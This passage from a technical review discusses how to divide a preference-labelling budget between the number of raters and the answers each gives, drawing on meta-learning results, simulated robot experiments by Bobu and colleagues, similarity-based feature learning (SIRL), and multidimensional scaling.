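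Having few answers per rater also causes a bias that adding raters doesn't remove. Suppose each rater answers two questions, and for everybody the score gap in favour of option A is 1.4 higher in the second question than in the first. Each rater also has a personal constant that shifts both gaps equally. Raters who pick A both times or B both times reveal little about the 1.4 difference, since an extreme constant explains their answers. Of those who change their answer, 80% switch from B to A. From this 80%, maximum likelihood with a constant fitted for every rater estimates the difference as 2.8, twice the true value, however many raters there are.

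Statisticians call this the incidental parameter problem. In this simple case, analysing only the raters who switch gives the correct 1.4. Wang and colleagues' guarantee for combining subspaces contains a similar bias term, which can be the largest part of the error but shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons.

### Dividing labels among tasks

The counts so far are minimums, but a developer also wants to know which n is best. *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?* (2021) studies this question for tasks instead of raters. Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues note there that earlier theoretical work on the same kind of problem, including that of Du and colleagues, doesn't address how to divide a fixed budget.

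Cioba and colleagues use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which finds a starting point for adaptation in the same way as Meta Reward Modeling. It uses half of each task's data to adapt and half to measure the error. They show that if tasks are statistically alike and the test error meets a further condition, giving every task the same amount of data is best. The remaining choice is how many tasks to have.

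In mixed linear regression, each task has its own p coefficients, drawn from a normal distribution around a common average. Under a fixed budget, a small number of data points per task, n, makes each adaptation noisy, while a large n leaves too few tasks to estimate the average well. For small adaptation steps and large budgets, the approximate test error has a single minimum at n = Cp, where C depends on the noise, the variation between tasks and the step size, but not on the budget. A larger budget should therefore go to more tasks, with n unchanged.

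With the paper's simulation settings (128 coefficients and an adaptation step of 0.3) and unit-variance inputs, the formula gives an optimum of about 38 data points per task, 19 for each half. A budget of 10,000 data points would then cover about 263 tasks. Reducing the step to 0.1 lowers the optimum to about 11.

Both optima are far below 128, the number of coefficients in a single task. This is possible because MAML learns one starting point for all tasks and moves only a short way from it for each, without determining the task's coefficients. A few data points are enough to choose the direction of that move. As the step shrinks towards zero, the method makes the same prediction for every task, and the formula's optimum shrinks too. The problem then becomes estimating an average, which is best done by spreading the data over as many tasks as possible.

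Cioba and colleagues found a similar pattern with neural networks on two image benchmarks. As the budget grew, the optimum settled at about 7 images per class on CIFAR-FS and about 10 on mini-ImageNet. Every task has five classes, so this is about 35 and 50 labels per task, half of them for measuring the error. At small budgets, the optimum was about 20 images per class on CIFAR-FS and 5 on mini-ImageNet. The accuracy curves were noisy and nearly flat at large budgets, so missing the optimum by a little hardly reduces accuracy.

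In another experiment, each task was a sine wave with its own height and phase. Those two numbers describe the task completely, and the data had no noise, but the best n was about 150 data points. The best n for a particular algorithm can therefore be much larger or smaller than the number of unknowns.

A rater resembles one of these tasks because each rater has personal parameters drawn from a population, the training answers are grouped by rater, and the aim is to adapt to a new rater from a few examples. But each data point in the regression problem is a number, which gives more information than a choice between two options. The regression tasks also differ equally in all p directions, so they have no small set of shared features to learn. The image tasks involve different classes, such as animals in one and furniture in another, whereas raters can disagree about the same pair of options.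 The figures of 35 and 50 labels are therefore not recommendations for preference data.

The effect of noise may carry over better. When Cioba and colleagues gave 20% of images a wrong label, the best number of images per task rose and the best number of tasks fell. In the regression formula, the best number per task also rises with noise. By analogy, less consistent raters should each answer more questions.

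Sun, Sohn and colleagues (2023), in *Label Budget Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, divided a budget between two kinds of task, classifying images and outlining the objects in them. An outline cost 20 times as much as a classification label. Spending 40% of the budget on classification improved on the initial model the most, by 21.3%, compared with 19.8% for an equal split. This is closer to choosing between groups of raters with different fees, such as doctors and members of the public, than to choosing m and n within one group.

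### When one answer per rater can still be enough

Barreto and colleagues' recommendation of n = 1 concerns only how close the training loss is to the true loss, not whether any rater's weights are known. If 1,000 raters each give one answer and have free weights, the weights can be adjusted to reproduce all 1,000 answers with almost any set of features. The training loss then falls close to zero even if the model has learned nothing useful. The bound for a search over models doesn't rule this out, because a class with separate free weights for each rater is so large that the bound becomes vacuous.

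So the recommendation and the impossibility theorem concern different targets. The theorem also assumes that the raters' ideal points can be anything, including values that happen to match the questions they received. Random sampling can remove this assumption.

The two height questions could instead go to different people, with one exact measurement from each person. The average gap is −0.15 in the group that compares 0.4 with 0.9, and 0 in the group that compares 0.6 with 0.4. An importance of 4 fits these averages only if the average ideal height is 0.61 in the first group and 0.50 in the second. If the developer assigned the questions at random, two large groups should have the same average ideal height, and only an importance of 1 is consistent with that.

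Averaging the formula for the gap over randomly assigned raters leaves M unchanged and replaces v with its population average. With ten features, there are then 65 unknowns, as many as for a single rater. Enough raters with one exact measurement each can determine M, even though no rater's ideal point is known. Wang and colleagues assume no distribution over raters, so their theorem doesn't rule this out.

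Real choices make it harder, because the share of people who pick an option also depends on how widely their ideals vary. The remaining signal can be weak, as it is for the two mug owners. Distance affected their pooled answers to only one question, in which one path was both farther from the laptop and higher. That path was chosen 60% of the time, while a model without distance would predict 62%, a difference of 2.5 percentage points before rounding. The difference equals two standard errors only after about 1,500 answers to that question.

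Linking answers shows that distance matters after 62 of them instead of about 1,500. If 31 people each answer a question about distance alone twice, judging afresh each time, about 68% should repeat their choice. If distance didn't matter, the figure would be 50%, and with 31 people that difference is two standard errors.

A method can also improve predictions when n is below the minimum. LoRe improved on a pooled model with roughly 2,470 answers from PRISM, too few to determine on their own the 4,096 coefficients in even one combination of its frozen features. Restrictions on the weights, like those in LoRe and partial pooling, allow a method to work below the minimum, but the results then depend partly on whether the restrictions suit the raters.

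## An experiment with 1, 10 and 50 simulated raters

Counting unknowns gives a minimum number of answers per rater, but the best number may be higher. The experiments on shared features described so far don't show what it is, because none of them varied the split at a fixed budget. Bobu and colleagues trained networks on a fixed total of preference queries from 1, 10 or 50 simulated raters and measured how well each network's features captured what the raters cared about. These networks were baselines for their own method, which asks about similarity instead.

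### Two robots with four features each

In one environment, a gridworld, a robot carries a cup across a 5 × 5 grid to the opposite corner, past a laptop and two obstacles. The network receives each path of nine positions as 19 numbers: two coordinates for each position and the final angle of the cup, which has seven possible values. If the robot moves one square at a time, there are only 70 routes between a given pair of corners, or 490 paths counting the seven angles. The simulated raters' preferences depend on four features, which are the distances to the three objects and the size of the angle.

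The other environment simulates a Jaco robot arm with seven joints, moving over a table near a laptop and a person. Each path has 21 time steps, and each step is described by 97 numbers giving the positions and orientations of the joints and objects, so the network receives 2,037 numbers per path. The true features are the hand's height above the table, whether it is upright, its horizontal distance from the laptop and its distance from the person. For this last feature, a hand in front of the person counts as closer than one to the side. Bobu and colleagues created varied paths by taking the shortest paths between 10,000 random pairs of start and end points and bending them at up to three places.

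In both environments, a rater's reward is a weighted sum of the four features, and the rater always picks the path with the higher reward. Raters differ only in their weights. The networks must learn the features from the raw numbers and the raters' choices.

### Splits and measures

A shared feature network turns each path into six numbers, two more than the number of true features. It has two hidden layers, each with 128 units for the gridworld and 1,024 for the robot arm. Each training rater has their own output network, which converts the six numbers into that rater's score. Training fits the shared and output networks together under the Bradley-Terry model.

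The budget ranged from 100 to 1,000 queries, divided equally among the raters.

| Budget (N) | Queries each, 1 rater | Queries each, 10 raters | Queries each, 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

Bobu and colleagues used two measures to compare these networks with an untrained one, whose connections had random strengths. To calculate one of them, the feature error, they froze the feature network and fitted a linear regression that predicts the four true features from the six learned ones. The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true values on paths they had not used to fit the regression.

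To measure preference accuracy, they picked 20 new reward functions at random to represent newcomers. They trained a new output network for each newcomer on 10 to 190 of that newcomer's answers, then calculated the share of further choices that the model predicted correctly. This training also adjusted the feature network, because freezing it gave worse results for every preference-trained version. Training on a newcomer can therefore partly make up for poor features, so the feature error measures more directly what each split achieved.

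### Ten raters did best in the gridworld

In the gridworld, the 10-rater network had a lower feature error than the networks trained on 1 or 50 raters. The 50-rater network had a higher error than the untrained network. Bobu and colleagues plot these errors and describe their order but don't give exact values.

The untrained network is a stronger baseline than it may seem, because its six outputs are arbitrary mixtures of the inputs, from which a regression can often recover part of a feature. Training can lose this information if fitting the raters' answers doesn't require it.

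The advantage of 10 raters over one didn't extend to newcomers. With the full budget of 1,000 queries, the 1-rater and 10-rater networks had similar preference accuracy in the gridworld, and only the 50-rater network differed clearly. The size of the budget made little difference there, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the environment.

In the robot-arm task, accuracy at N = 100 was close to the untrained network's under all three splits. At N = 1,000, more raters did not reliably improve accuracy. Across the two environments, the untrained network often did better than networks trained on preferences.

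### Why one rater is too few

Bobu and colleagues suggest that the 1-rater network overfits to the only preference in its training data. More data normally reduces overfitting, but even unlimited answers from one rater reveal only one blend of the features.

The single rater weights all four features equally, so the blend here is their sum. If the features varied independently and by the same amount, the sum would account for a quarter of the variation in each. The network may keep more information about the separate features, but that doesn't improve its fit.

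Ten or 50 raters with randomly chosen weights almost certainly provide enough different blends to separate all four features.

### Why 50 raters did worse than 10

Bobu and colleagues explain the result for 50 raters by saying that each rater supplies too little data. The arithmetic supports this at N = 100, where each rater gives only two answers, too few to determine four weights, let alone test the features.

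At N = 1,000, the number of answers doesn't explain the failure. Each of the 50 raters gives 16 answers beyond the first four, for a total of 800. If the gridworld's features were weighted sums of its 19 inputs, there would be 4 × (19 − 4) = 60 unknowns to learn. The true features include distances, which are harder to learn than weighted sums, but 800 answers is still far more than 60.

The same formula gives 4 × (2,037 − 4) = 8,132 unknowns for the robot arm, more than any split of 1,000 answers could determine. That may be why no number of raters stood out there. The real number of unknowns is probably much smaller, because an arm moves only a little between time steps and many of the inputs are nearly duplicates.

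The count assumes exact score gaps, while the raters only choose between two paths. We can work out how much this weakens the test. Suppose a model has learned k features that have nothing to do with a rater's choices. By adjusting the rater's k weights, it can still fit all n answers with probability

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, k−1)] / 2ⁿ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. (This holds for questions in general position when n is at least k. With fewer answers, a fit is always possible.)

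| Answers from the rater | Chance of a fit with 4 weights | Chance of a fit with 6 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 25% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The networks have six learned features, so the last column applies to them. Ten choices per rater are a weak test of the features, but 20 are a fairly strong one, especially with 50 raters. Binary answers alone therefore don't explain the failure at N = 1,000 either.

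The size of the output networks is a more likely reason. In the calculation, each rater has six weights, but a network with hidden layers can combine the six features in more complicated ways. Bobu and colleagues specify the output networks only for newcomers, whose networks have two hidden layers of 128 units in the gridworld. If the training raters' networks were the same size, each had about 17,500 adjustable numbers, nearly as many as the 19,800 in the shared feature network. The networks for 50 raters would then have had about 877,000 adjustable numbers in total, fitted to 1,000 answers.

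An output network of that size can reproduce 20 choices from almost any features, so a good fit is little evidence that the features are right. It can probably reproduce 100 choices too, but gradient-based training often finds simple fits before complicated ones, and a simple rule that fits 100 choices is less likely to do so by chance than one that fits 20.

Barreto and colleagues recommend making the shared part of a model much larger than the part specific to each person, so that newcomers need to answer few questions. With large output networks, the model comes closer to having a separate reward model for each rater. Shenfeld and colleagues found that separate models needed about 25 times as many answers from a user to reach the same performance as their shared-feature model.

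Another possibility is to use fewer output networks. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes one representation for the whole population and a separate decoder, the output network that turns features into rewards, for each subpopulation. If 50 raters formed five equal groups, each output network would learn from 200 answers at N = 1,000 instead of 20. But people in the same group would need to have similar preferences.

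Spurious correlations may also have contributed. Bobu and colleagues suggest them as the reason the untrained network often won, since a network can learn features that correlate with the training choices but are not what the raters care about. Such coincidences are common when each rater gives few answers. Suppose an input is unrelated to a rater's preferences and points to either path with equal probability. It will match at least 15 of the rater's 20 choices, or contradict at least 15, about 4% of the time. Among 2,037 such inputs, we would expect about 84 to do so. With 100 choices and a threshold of 75, the expected number is about 0.001.

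These coincidences differ from one rater to the next. A feature network trained to fit all 50 raters may therefore use its six outputs for many accidental patterns, leaving less room for the real features. Bobu and colleagues didn't vary the size of the output networks or test for such patterns, so their experiment doesn't show how much each of these problems contributed.

### Idealised raters and random questions

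Ten raters may not be the best number even for the gridworld, since the study tested only 1, 10 and 50. The best number also depends on there being only four features, because more features need more raters.

Bobu and colleagues describe the single rater as hypothetical and ideal, because giving equal weight to all four features ensures that none goes unnoticed. A developer could not expect to find a rater this good, since a real person might ignore the laptop entirely. The comparison with 10 raters is therefore biased in favor of the 1-rater split.

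Unlike real people, the simulated raters never make mistakes. If they did, 20 answers would reveal less about each rater's weights, which would probably hurt the 50-rater split most. But answers without mistakes also don't show how strong a preference is, because a rater who barely prefers a path chooses it every time, just like one who strongly prefers it.

The questions in the study were also chosen at random. Choosing them carefully helped Shenfeld and colleagues with newcomers, and might also reduce the number of questions each training rater needs to answer. But good questions are harder to choose before the model has learned any useful features.

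### A later comparison with simpler output networks

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) made a similar comparison in *Context Matters*, with 1, 10, 25 and 50 simulated raters. This is the paper with the kitchen-utensil study, also listed as *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features*. Their robot arm carries a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task has three features, and the context can change how much a feature matters. For example, distance from the stove matters only when the stove is on.

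Each rater's output is a weighted sum of seven learned features. The simulated raters sometimes make mistakes and can call two options equal. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues trained the networks on 100 queries when context affected one feature and on 300 when it affected all three, then tested them on 10 new reward functions.

| Raters (m) | Queries each, N = 100 | Queries each, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
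| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 25 | 4 | 12 |
| 50 | 2 | 6 |

With 100 queries, the networks trained on 1 and 10 raters did best in most cases. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute the weak results with 25 and 50 raters to having only four and two queries per rater. With 300 queries, the 10-rater and 25-rater networks did best in most environments, and the 1-rater network remained competitive. After five answers from each newcomer, the best preference-trained network predicted between 71% and 75% of choices correctly, depending on the environment.

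The count of unknowns fits these results well if we count learned features instead of true ones. With seven free weights, a rater's answers start to test the features only from the eighth answer. The splits with 25 and 50 raters at N = 100 and with 50 raters at N = 300 give each rater fewer than eight answers, and none of them was among the strongest. But two budgets are not enough to establish a threshold, and the larger budget came with a more complicated task.

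Poorly chosen training settings probably don't explain the weak result with 50 raters here, because Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tuned the settings on the 50-rater network and reused them for the others. Bobu and colleagues also used the same settings for all their splits, but don't report which split they tuned them on.

Neither study includes the most informative test, which would collect 20 answers from each of 50 raters and use simple weighted sums as outputs. If large output networks caused the failure in the gridworld, this setup should learn better features. In the tests by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 50 raters gave at most six answers each.

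Their single rater, like the one in the earlier study, gives every feature equal weight. The other raters' weights are each −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A rater picked at random from all possible combinations of these weights would ignore at least one of the three features 49% of the time, so an ordinary single rater would often have been a worse source of features.

The 25-rater network joined the strongest group when the budget tripled, which agrees with Cioba and colleagues' finding that larger budgets should go mainly to more tasks instead of more data per task. At both budgets, the best splits gave each rater about 10 or more answers. This range applies to networks that learn a few features from raw robot data and isn't a general minimum. LoRe worked with fewer answers per rater on PRISM, but it started from existing features and so had much less to learn from the answers.

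## Similarity questions in place of preference questions

To learn good features, the preference-trained networks needed enough raters to cover everything people care about and enough answers from each rater to fit that rater's output network. Bobu and colleagues designed SIRL (similarity-based implicit representation learning) to learn features without fitting anyone's reward. Raters judge which paths are alike, and nobody says which path is better until the features are learned.

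### Three paths and a loss

In a similarity query, a rater sees three paths and picks the two that are most alike. If the query instead asked whether a single pair is similar, each rater would have to decide how alike two paths must be to count as similar, and people are better at relative judgments. *VICE* (2022), which learns features from the same kind of question about objects, gives two more reasons for the format. People use rating scales differently, and choosing between three answers reduces the effect of those differences. With no reference object, a rater also has to compare all three pairs, which may encourage them to consider more than one feature, though this is speculation.

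The feature network turns each path into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Training should move the two similar paths together and the third one away. If the rater says that A and C are alike, the symmetric triplet loss is

max( d(A,C) − d(A,B) + α, 0 ) + max( d(C,A) − d(C,B) + α, 0 )

where d is the squared distance between two points and α is a margin that the developer chooses. The first term is zero when A is closer to C than to B by at least the margin. The second makes the same demand from C's side, because neither of the two similar paths is the reference.

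Suppose the network has two outputs and the margin is 0.5. The network starts with A at (0, 0), B at (0, 0.5) and C at (1, 0). This puts A closer to B than to C, which contradicts the rater. Training might move them to (0.2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0).

| | d(A,C) | d(A,B) | d(C,B) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| After | 0.16 | 1.04 | 1.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

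Once both terms are zero, this answer has no further effect on training. Without a margin, the network could reduce the loss to zero by putting every path at the same point, but with a margin of 0.5, that would give a loss of 1.0 for every answer.

### Why raters with opposite tastes can share a dataset

We can add a path C to the example of the two mug owners and their paths A and B, where C is slightly closer to the laptop and slightly higher than A.

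| Path | Distance, height | Score: fears spills | Score: espresso drinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.4 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| B | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7, 0.5 | 1.9 | −0.9 |

The owners rank the three paths in opposite orders, so pooling their preferences hides the importance of distance. But the squared distance between the features of A and C is 0.02, compared with 0.37 for B and C and 0.49 for A and B, so both owners should say A and C are alike. They should still agree if each feature is weighted by how much they care about it, because the weights are squared when computing distance, and (−2)² equals 2².

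With preference queries, each rater's first few answers go to fitting that rater's personal weights. Similarity queries leave the network no such weights to fit if everyone judges similarity in the same way, so every answer helps to test the features under any split, even 1,000 raters answering one question each.

A single rater might even be enough. Preference queries can't reveal a feature that the rater's reward ignores. Bobu and colleagues argue that similarity judgments draw more broadly on what matters across all the tasks the person has in mind. Someone who doesn't care today how high the robot carries a mug may still notice that one path is much higher than the others.

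### SIRL in simulation

Bobu and colleagues gave SIRL between 100 and 1,000 similarity queries in the gridworld and robot-arm tasks, and gave the preference-trained networks the same number of preference queries. A simulated human answered each similarity query by computing the four true features of each of the three paths and picking the two paths whose features were closest.

They tested two versions of SIRL, one starting from random connections and the other from a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is a network that learns, without any human answers, to compress paths into a few numbers and reconstruct them.

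With enough queries, both versions had a lower feature error than every baseline in both environments, including the 10-rater network, which was the best preference-trained network in the gridworld. At 1,000 queries, both versions also predicted newcomers' choices better than every baseline.

The robot-arm results at 100 queries were much worse. SIRL without pre-training performed no better than random, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to freezing its feature network while fitting newcomers' rewards. The pre-trained version performed like the VAE alone, so the similarity answers added little. Both versions began to beat the baselines only with larger budgets. At 1,000 queries, pre-training helped in the gridworld but hurt in the robot-arm task, where the VAE alone did far worse than the other baselines.

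SIRL worked better with frozen features, unlike the preference-trained networks. Its advantage at 1,000 queries therefore came from the similarity answers, not from later corrections to the features. However, frozen features cannot be corrected if they are bad, so a small similarity budget is risky.

The simulation favours SIRL in one respect, because the same four features, equally weighted, generated the similarity answers and defined the feature error. SIRL therefore received direct information about what the test measured. The simulated human also made no mistakes and had only one way of judging similarity. Dividing the queries among 50 copies of this human would have changed nothing, so the simulation couldn't show whether the number of raters matters for SIRL.

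Equal numbers of queries may also require unequal effort, because a similarity query shows three paths and a preference query shows two. In *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014) note that the number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of items. A hundred paths give 161,700 sets of three. They found that simple changes to how a crowdsourcing page displays the task could give much better results.

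### A study with ten people

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people from their campus, most with technical backgrounds. The study used the simulated robot arm with only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each person practised, answered 100 similarity queries, and then answered 100 preference queries for an assigned scenario. In one scenario, the kitchen was smoky and the mug was empty, so the robot had to stay high above the table and close to the laptop.

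The researchers trained one feature network on all 1,000 similarity answers and compared it with a network whose connections were random. For each person, they fitted a reward to 70% of the preference answers and tested it on the other 30%, repeating this with 50 different splits. For a stricter test, they trained the features on nine people's similarity answers and used those features to predict the tenth person's preferences. They also tested both networks on ten simulated rewards, which removed human error from the preference answers.

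The SIRL features predicted the two true features twice as well as the random features did (p < 0.0001). The results for preference accuracy were weaker.

| Preference answers from | F(1, 18) | p | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who also supplied similarity answers | 6.02 | 0.025 | 25% |
| A person left out of feature training | 4.75 | 0.043 | 21% |
| Simulated raters | 16.11 | < 0.001 | 47% |

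(The last column follows from the F statistics. It is the share of the variation in accuracy that the choice of network accounts for.)

The results for the left-out people were almost the same as for the others, which is the best evidence that a newcomer can use features learned from other people's similarity answers. But neither result with real preferences is very secure. A standard correction for three tests would require p below 0.017, and only the result with simulated preferences meets that threshold. The tests' 18 degrees of freedom also suggest that they treat the two networks' scores for the same person as independent. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was much smaller than in the simulation, partly because people found it hard to compare the robot's movements on a flat screen.

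The random network was used as the comparison because it was the best realistic baseline in the simulation. The study therefore shows that training on similarity answers from real people is better than no training. It doesn't show that similarity answers are better than preference answers from the same people. It also doesn't test the choice of m, because every network was trained on nine or ten people. The study did collect most of the data needed to compare the two kinds of answers. A network could have been trained on nine people's 900 preference answers and tested on the tenth person's choices, and training on fewer people could have shown how much the number of people matters.

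The researchers had also described both features to the participants before the first query. They say they almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. People who have just heard that height and distance matter are more likely to agree on what makes two paths alike.

Even so, some participants struggled to weigh the two features against each other. Suppose path D has a distance from the laptop of 0.2 and a height of 0.2, path E is farther away at (0.7, 0.2), and path F is higher at (0.2, 0.8). If distance counts four times as much as height, the weighted squared difference is 1.00 between D and E and 0.36 between D and F, so D and F are the most alike. If height counts four times as much as distance, the values are 0.25 and 1.44, so D and E are the most alike. To answer, a rater has to decide how much each feature matters, which is partly a question about preferences. Bobu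 and colleagues concede that similarity queries might not be entirely independent of preferences.

### Do people agree on what is alike?

The mug owners agreed because their weights differed only in sign. People whose weights differ in size can give different answers, as the three paths above show. If 60% of raters pair D with E and 40% pair D with F, the pooled loss is lowest when the network places D closer to E than to F by the full margin. With a margin of 0.5, the average loss is then 0.40, compared with 0.50 if D is equally far from both. So the features describe the majority's idea of similarity, and a developer again needs many raters to find out what that is.

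The evidence on how much people agree is mixed. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* reports that all but two of 120 correlations between pairs of people were significantly above zero, but a correlation above zero can still leave plenty of disagreement. One person arranged the objects by shape, while the others arranged them by category.

High agreement between averages isn't strong evidence that individuals agree, either. *Food, mammals, & countries* divided its participants into random halves and found that the two halves' pooled similarity judgments matched closely, with estimated reliabilities of 0.94, 0.97 and 0.87 for the three kinds of item. But an average over 100 people can have a reliability of 0.94 even when any two of them correlate at only 0.14.

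Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 individuals questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person saw 36 pairs twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so most answers were not random. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* reports that agreement between people was only 50% on average, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the target animal or politician. These figures can't all be the share of pairs of people who agree, because with two possible answers and about 90 people per target, that share can't fall below about 49%. The 50% may therefore not be comparable with the 88%.

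Their cluster analysis gives better evidence of stable differences. They grouped people by their answers, allowing for how often individuals changed their minds, and found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. People were mostly unaware of this variety and typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even when hardly anyone did. Raters with an unusual idea of similarity are therefore unlikely to warn the developer about it.

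Psychologists have long had a model for such differences. Multidimensional scaling places items in a space so that the distances between them match people's similarity judgments. INDSCAL, which John Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang introduced in 1970, keeps one set of positions for everybody but lets each person stretch or shrink the dimensions. *Learning Effects in Concept Association* (2026) describes each person's weight as the importance they give to a dimension. For rater h and items i and j,

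d_h(i, j)² = Σ w_hr (x_ir − x_jr)²

where x_ir is the position of item i on dimension r, and w_hr is how much that dimension counts for the rater.

Recording who answered also helps identify the features in this model. Rotating all the points together leaves the distances between them unchanged, so pooled answers can't show whether the features are distance and height or their sum and difference. *Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing* (2022) explains that individual weights remove this ambiguity. If one person stretches the space along distance and another along height, only one set of axes fits both.

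Older methods of this type needed many judgments from each person. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, used a neural network that estimates a new person's weights from a few answers. On a dataset in which 504 people picked the odd one out of three faces, a model of the whole population predicted 58.8% of answers correctly. Adjusting the weights to 20 answers from each person raised this to 65.0%, and raised accuracy on faces the model had never seen from 57.4% to 62.9%. In another face dataset, where people agreed more closely, the gain was at most one percentage point.

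For faces, changing the importance of shared dimensions was generally enough, and more flexible models added little. But when people rated artworks, about 28% of them leaned the opposite way from the population on a dimension from abstract to figurative, although this share was much smaller in another group who rated the same works. These raters were judging quality rather than similarity. Like the two mug owners, people who disagree about whether abstract art is better could still agree on which paintings are abstract.

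A developer who expects raters to judge similarity differently can give each one personal similarity weights, but fitting those weights takes some of every rater's answers, as it does with preference queries. With 50 raters giving 20 answers each, Higashi's 20 answers per person would use up the whole budget. *Jointly Learning Multiple Measures of Similarities from Triplet Comparisons* (2015) learns several notions of similarity together, with shared positions and a separate table of weights for each notion. On most datasets, this predicted answers better than pooling all the data or learning each notion separately, especially when triplets were scarce. A developer could use one table for each group of raters who share the same criteria, instead of one for each rater.

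Differences between raters can also be useful. *MM-MDS* suggests that each person probably relies on a few features, such as the colour or posture of teddy bears, and may ignore others completely. Combining their answers can reveal more dimensions than any one person uses. One rater would be enough if everyone judged similarity in the same way, but when people differ, a single rater might never consider the bears' height.

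A developer could reduce disagreement by telling raters what to compare. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* gave people different instructions for the same kind of three-way question, asking about appearance, use, or where they would find the objects. But the developer would then have to know already which features matter, which is what the questions were meant to find out.

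### Preferences still need their own queries

Similarity answers don't show which option a person wants, because reversing all of their preferences would leave the distances between paths unchanged. SIRL therefore still needed preference answers from each newcomer in the simulation, and the study with real people used 70 preference answers per person to fit the rewards. These answers are in addition to the similarity budget.

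If 1,000 answers have to cover both steps, the developer must divide them between similarity queries, which are used to learn the features, and preference queries, which are used to learn personal weights. Collecting 10 preference answers from each of 50 people uses half the budget and leaves 500 similarity queries. Collecting 18 from each person leaves only 100, the number at which SIRL failed in the robot-arm task. If the target is the average preference, the preference part of the budget should still go to many raters.

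### Other sources of features

Similarity queries are one of several ways to learn features without fitting rewards. Self-supervised methods like the VAE need no raters, so there is no m to choose. However, they learn features that help reconstruct a path, and the VAE's poor results with the robot arm show that these may not be the features people care about.

People can also teach features directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) groups similarity queries with feature traces. In a feature trace, a person demonstrates a single feature and the system learns its values. To teach distance from the laptop, for example, someone might guide the robot's arm steadily towards it. One person who knows the relevant features could teach them to a robot that serves many others. But people can't always break what they care about into separate features, so Bobu and colleagues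 turned to similarity.

Raters can also make comparisons in words. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) learns a representation that links robot movements to sentences comparing them. A remark that one path is higher than another describes a feature without revealing which path the speaker prefers.

Some recent work with triplets mixes similarity with preference. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) defines how well a robot's visual features match a person's by whether both place the same videos closer together. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) also trains features on three-way answers, but calls them triplet preferences and aims for features that match what people want. If raters group the videos they like, two people with opposite tastes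 may give conflicting answers, so pooling the answers is no longer safe.

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) introduces CLEA, which uses the same symmetric loss as SIRL without asking anyone about similarity. In the study, 25 people designed signals for a small household robot by browsing up to 100 videos, sounds or head movements at a time. The researchers assumed that the options a person tried on the robot were alike, and that the ones they ignored were also alike. Each triplet combined two options from one of these sets with one from the other. People tried an option about every 9 seconds, while choosing a favourite from three took 27 seconds.

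A separate group of 42 people then ranked options, and the researchers measured how quickly a linear reward came to match each person's favourite over 100 pairwise comparisons. The scores below are for eight learned features, and higher is better. AE is an autoencoder, a simpler relative of the VAE.

| Type of signal | AE | VAE | CLEA | CLEA + AE | CLEA + VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.024 | 0.269 | 0.012 | 0.315 | 0.196 |
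| Sound | 0.038 | 0.234 | 0.058 | 0.260 | 0.438 |
| Head movement | 0.014 | 0.207 | 0.284 | 0.079 | 0.009 |

A different version of CLEA was best for each type of signal. CLEA alone did worse than the VAE on video and sound, so human data helped there only when combined with self-supervised learning. Across five feature-list sizes and three signal types, a CLEA version was best in 13 of 15 cases, but including three versions made this more likely. When a neural network predicted people's choices instead, the methods differed significantly on video (η² = 0.58) and sound (η² = 0.53). For head movements, pairwise tests found no significant differences, and random features were among the best.

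CLEA's features worked for people who hadn't supplied the training data, but the triplets still depend on taste. People try out what appeals to them, and two options count as similar when a person ignored both, even if for opposite reasons. Dennler and colleagues didn't compare CLEA with similarity queries or vary the number of people who supplied the training data.

When the features are already known, a developer can ask people which one led to their choice. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this with seven features of driving, including speed and distance from other cars. In simulations with up to 40 queries, adding the question about features brought the learned weights closer to the true ones than comparisons alone did. The added question can reduce the number of preference queries each person has to answer, but it doesn't help discover features.

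Asking people to name a feature may also make their preference answers more consistent. In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues estimated reliability, β, at 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 when people also named a feature. When two options differ in score by 0.5, that increase raises the probability of picking the better one from 69% to 94%. Part of the improvement could come from easier questions, because their method tends to choose pairs that differ in only a few features.

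## How surveys and preference datasets divide their questions

Market researchers have long had to decide how many people to interview and how many questions to ask each one. Their evidence comes from real respondents, who get tired and change how they answer as they go. The formulas and most of the simulations don't include these effects.

### Respondents against tasks in conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis infers what people value in a product from their choices. A respondent might see three laptops that differ in brand, price and battery life, and pick one. After several such choices, a statistical model estimates how much each brand, price and battery life adds to a laptop's appeal. These amounts, which market researchers call partworths, play the same role as rater weights.

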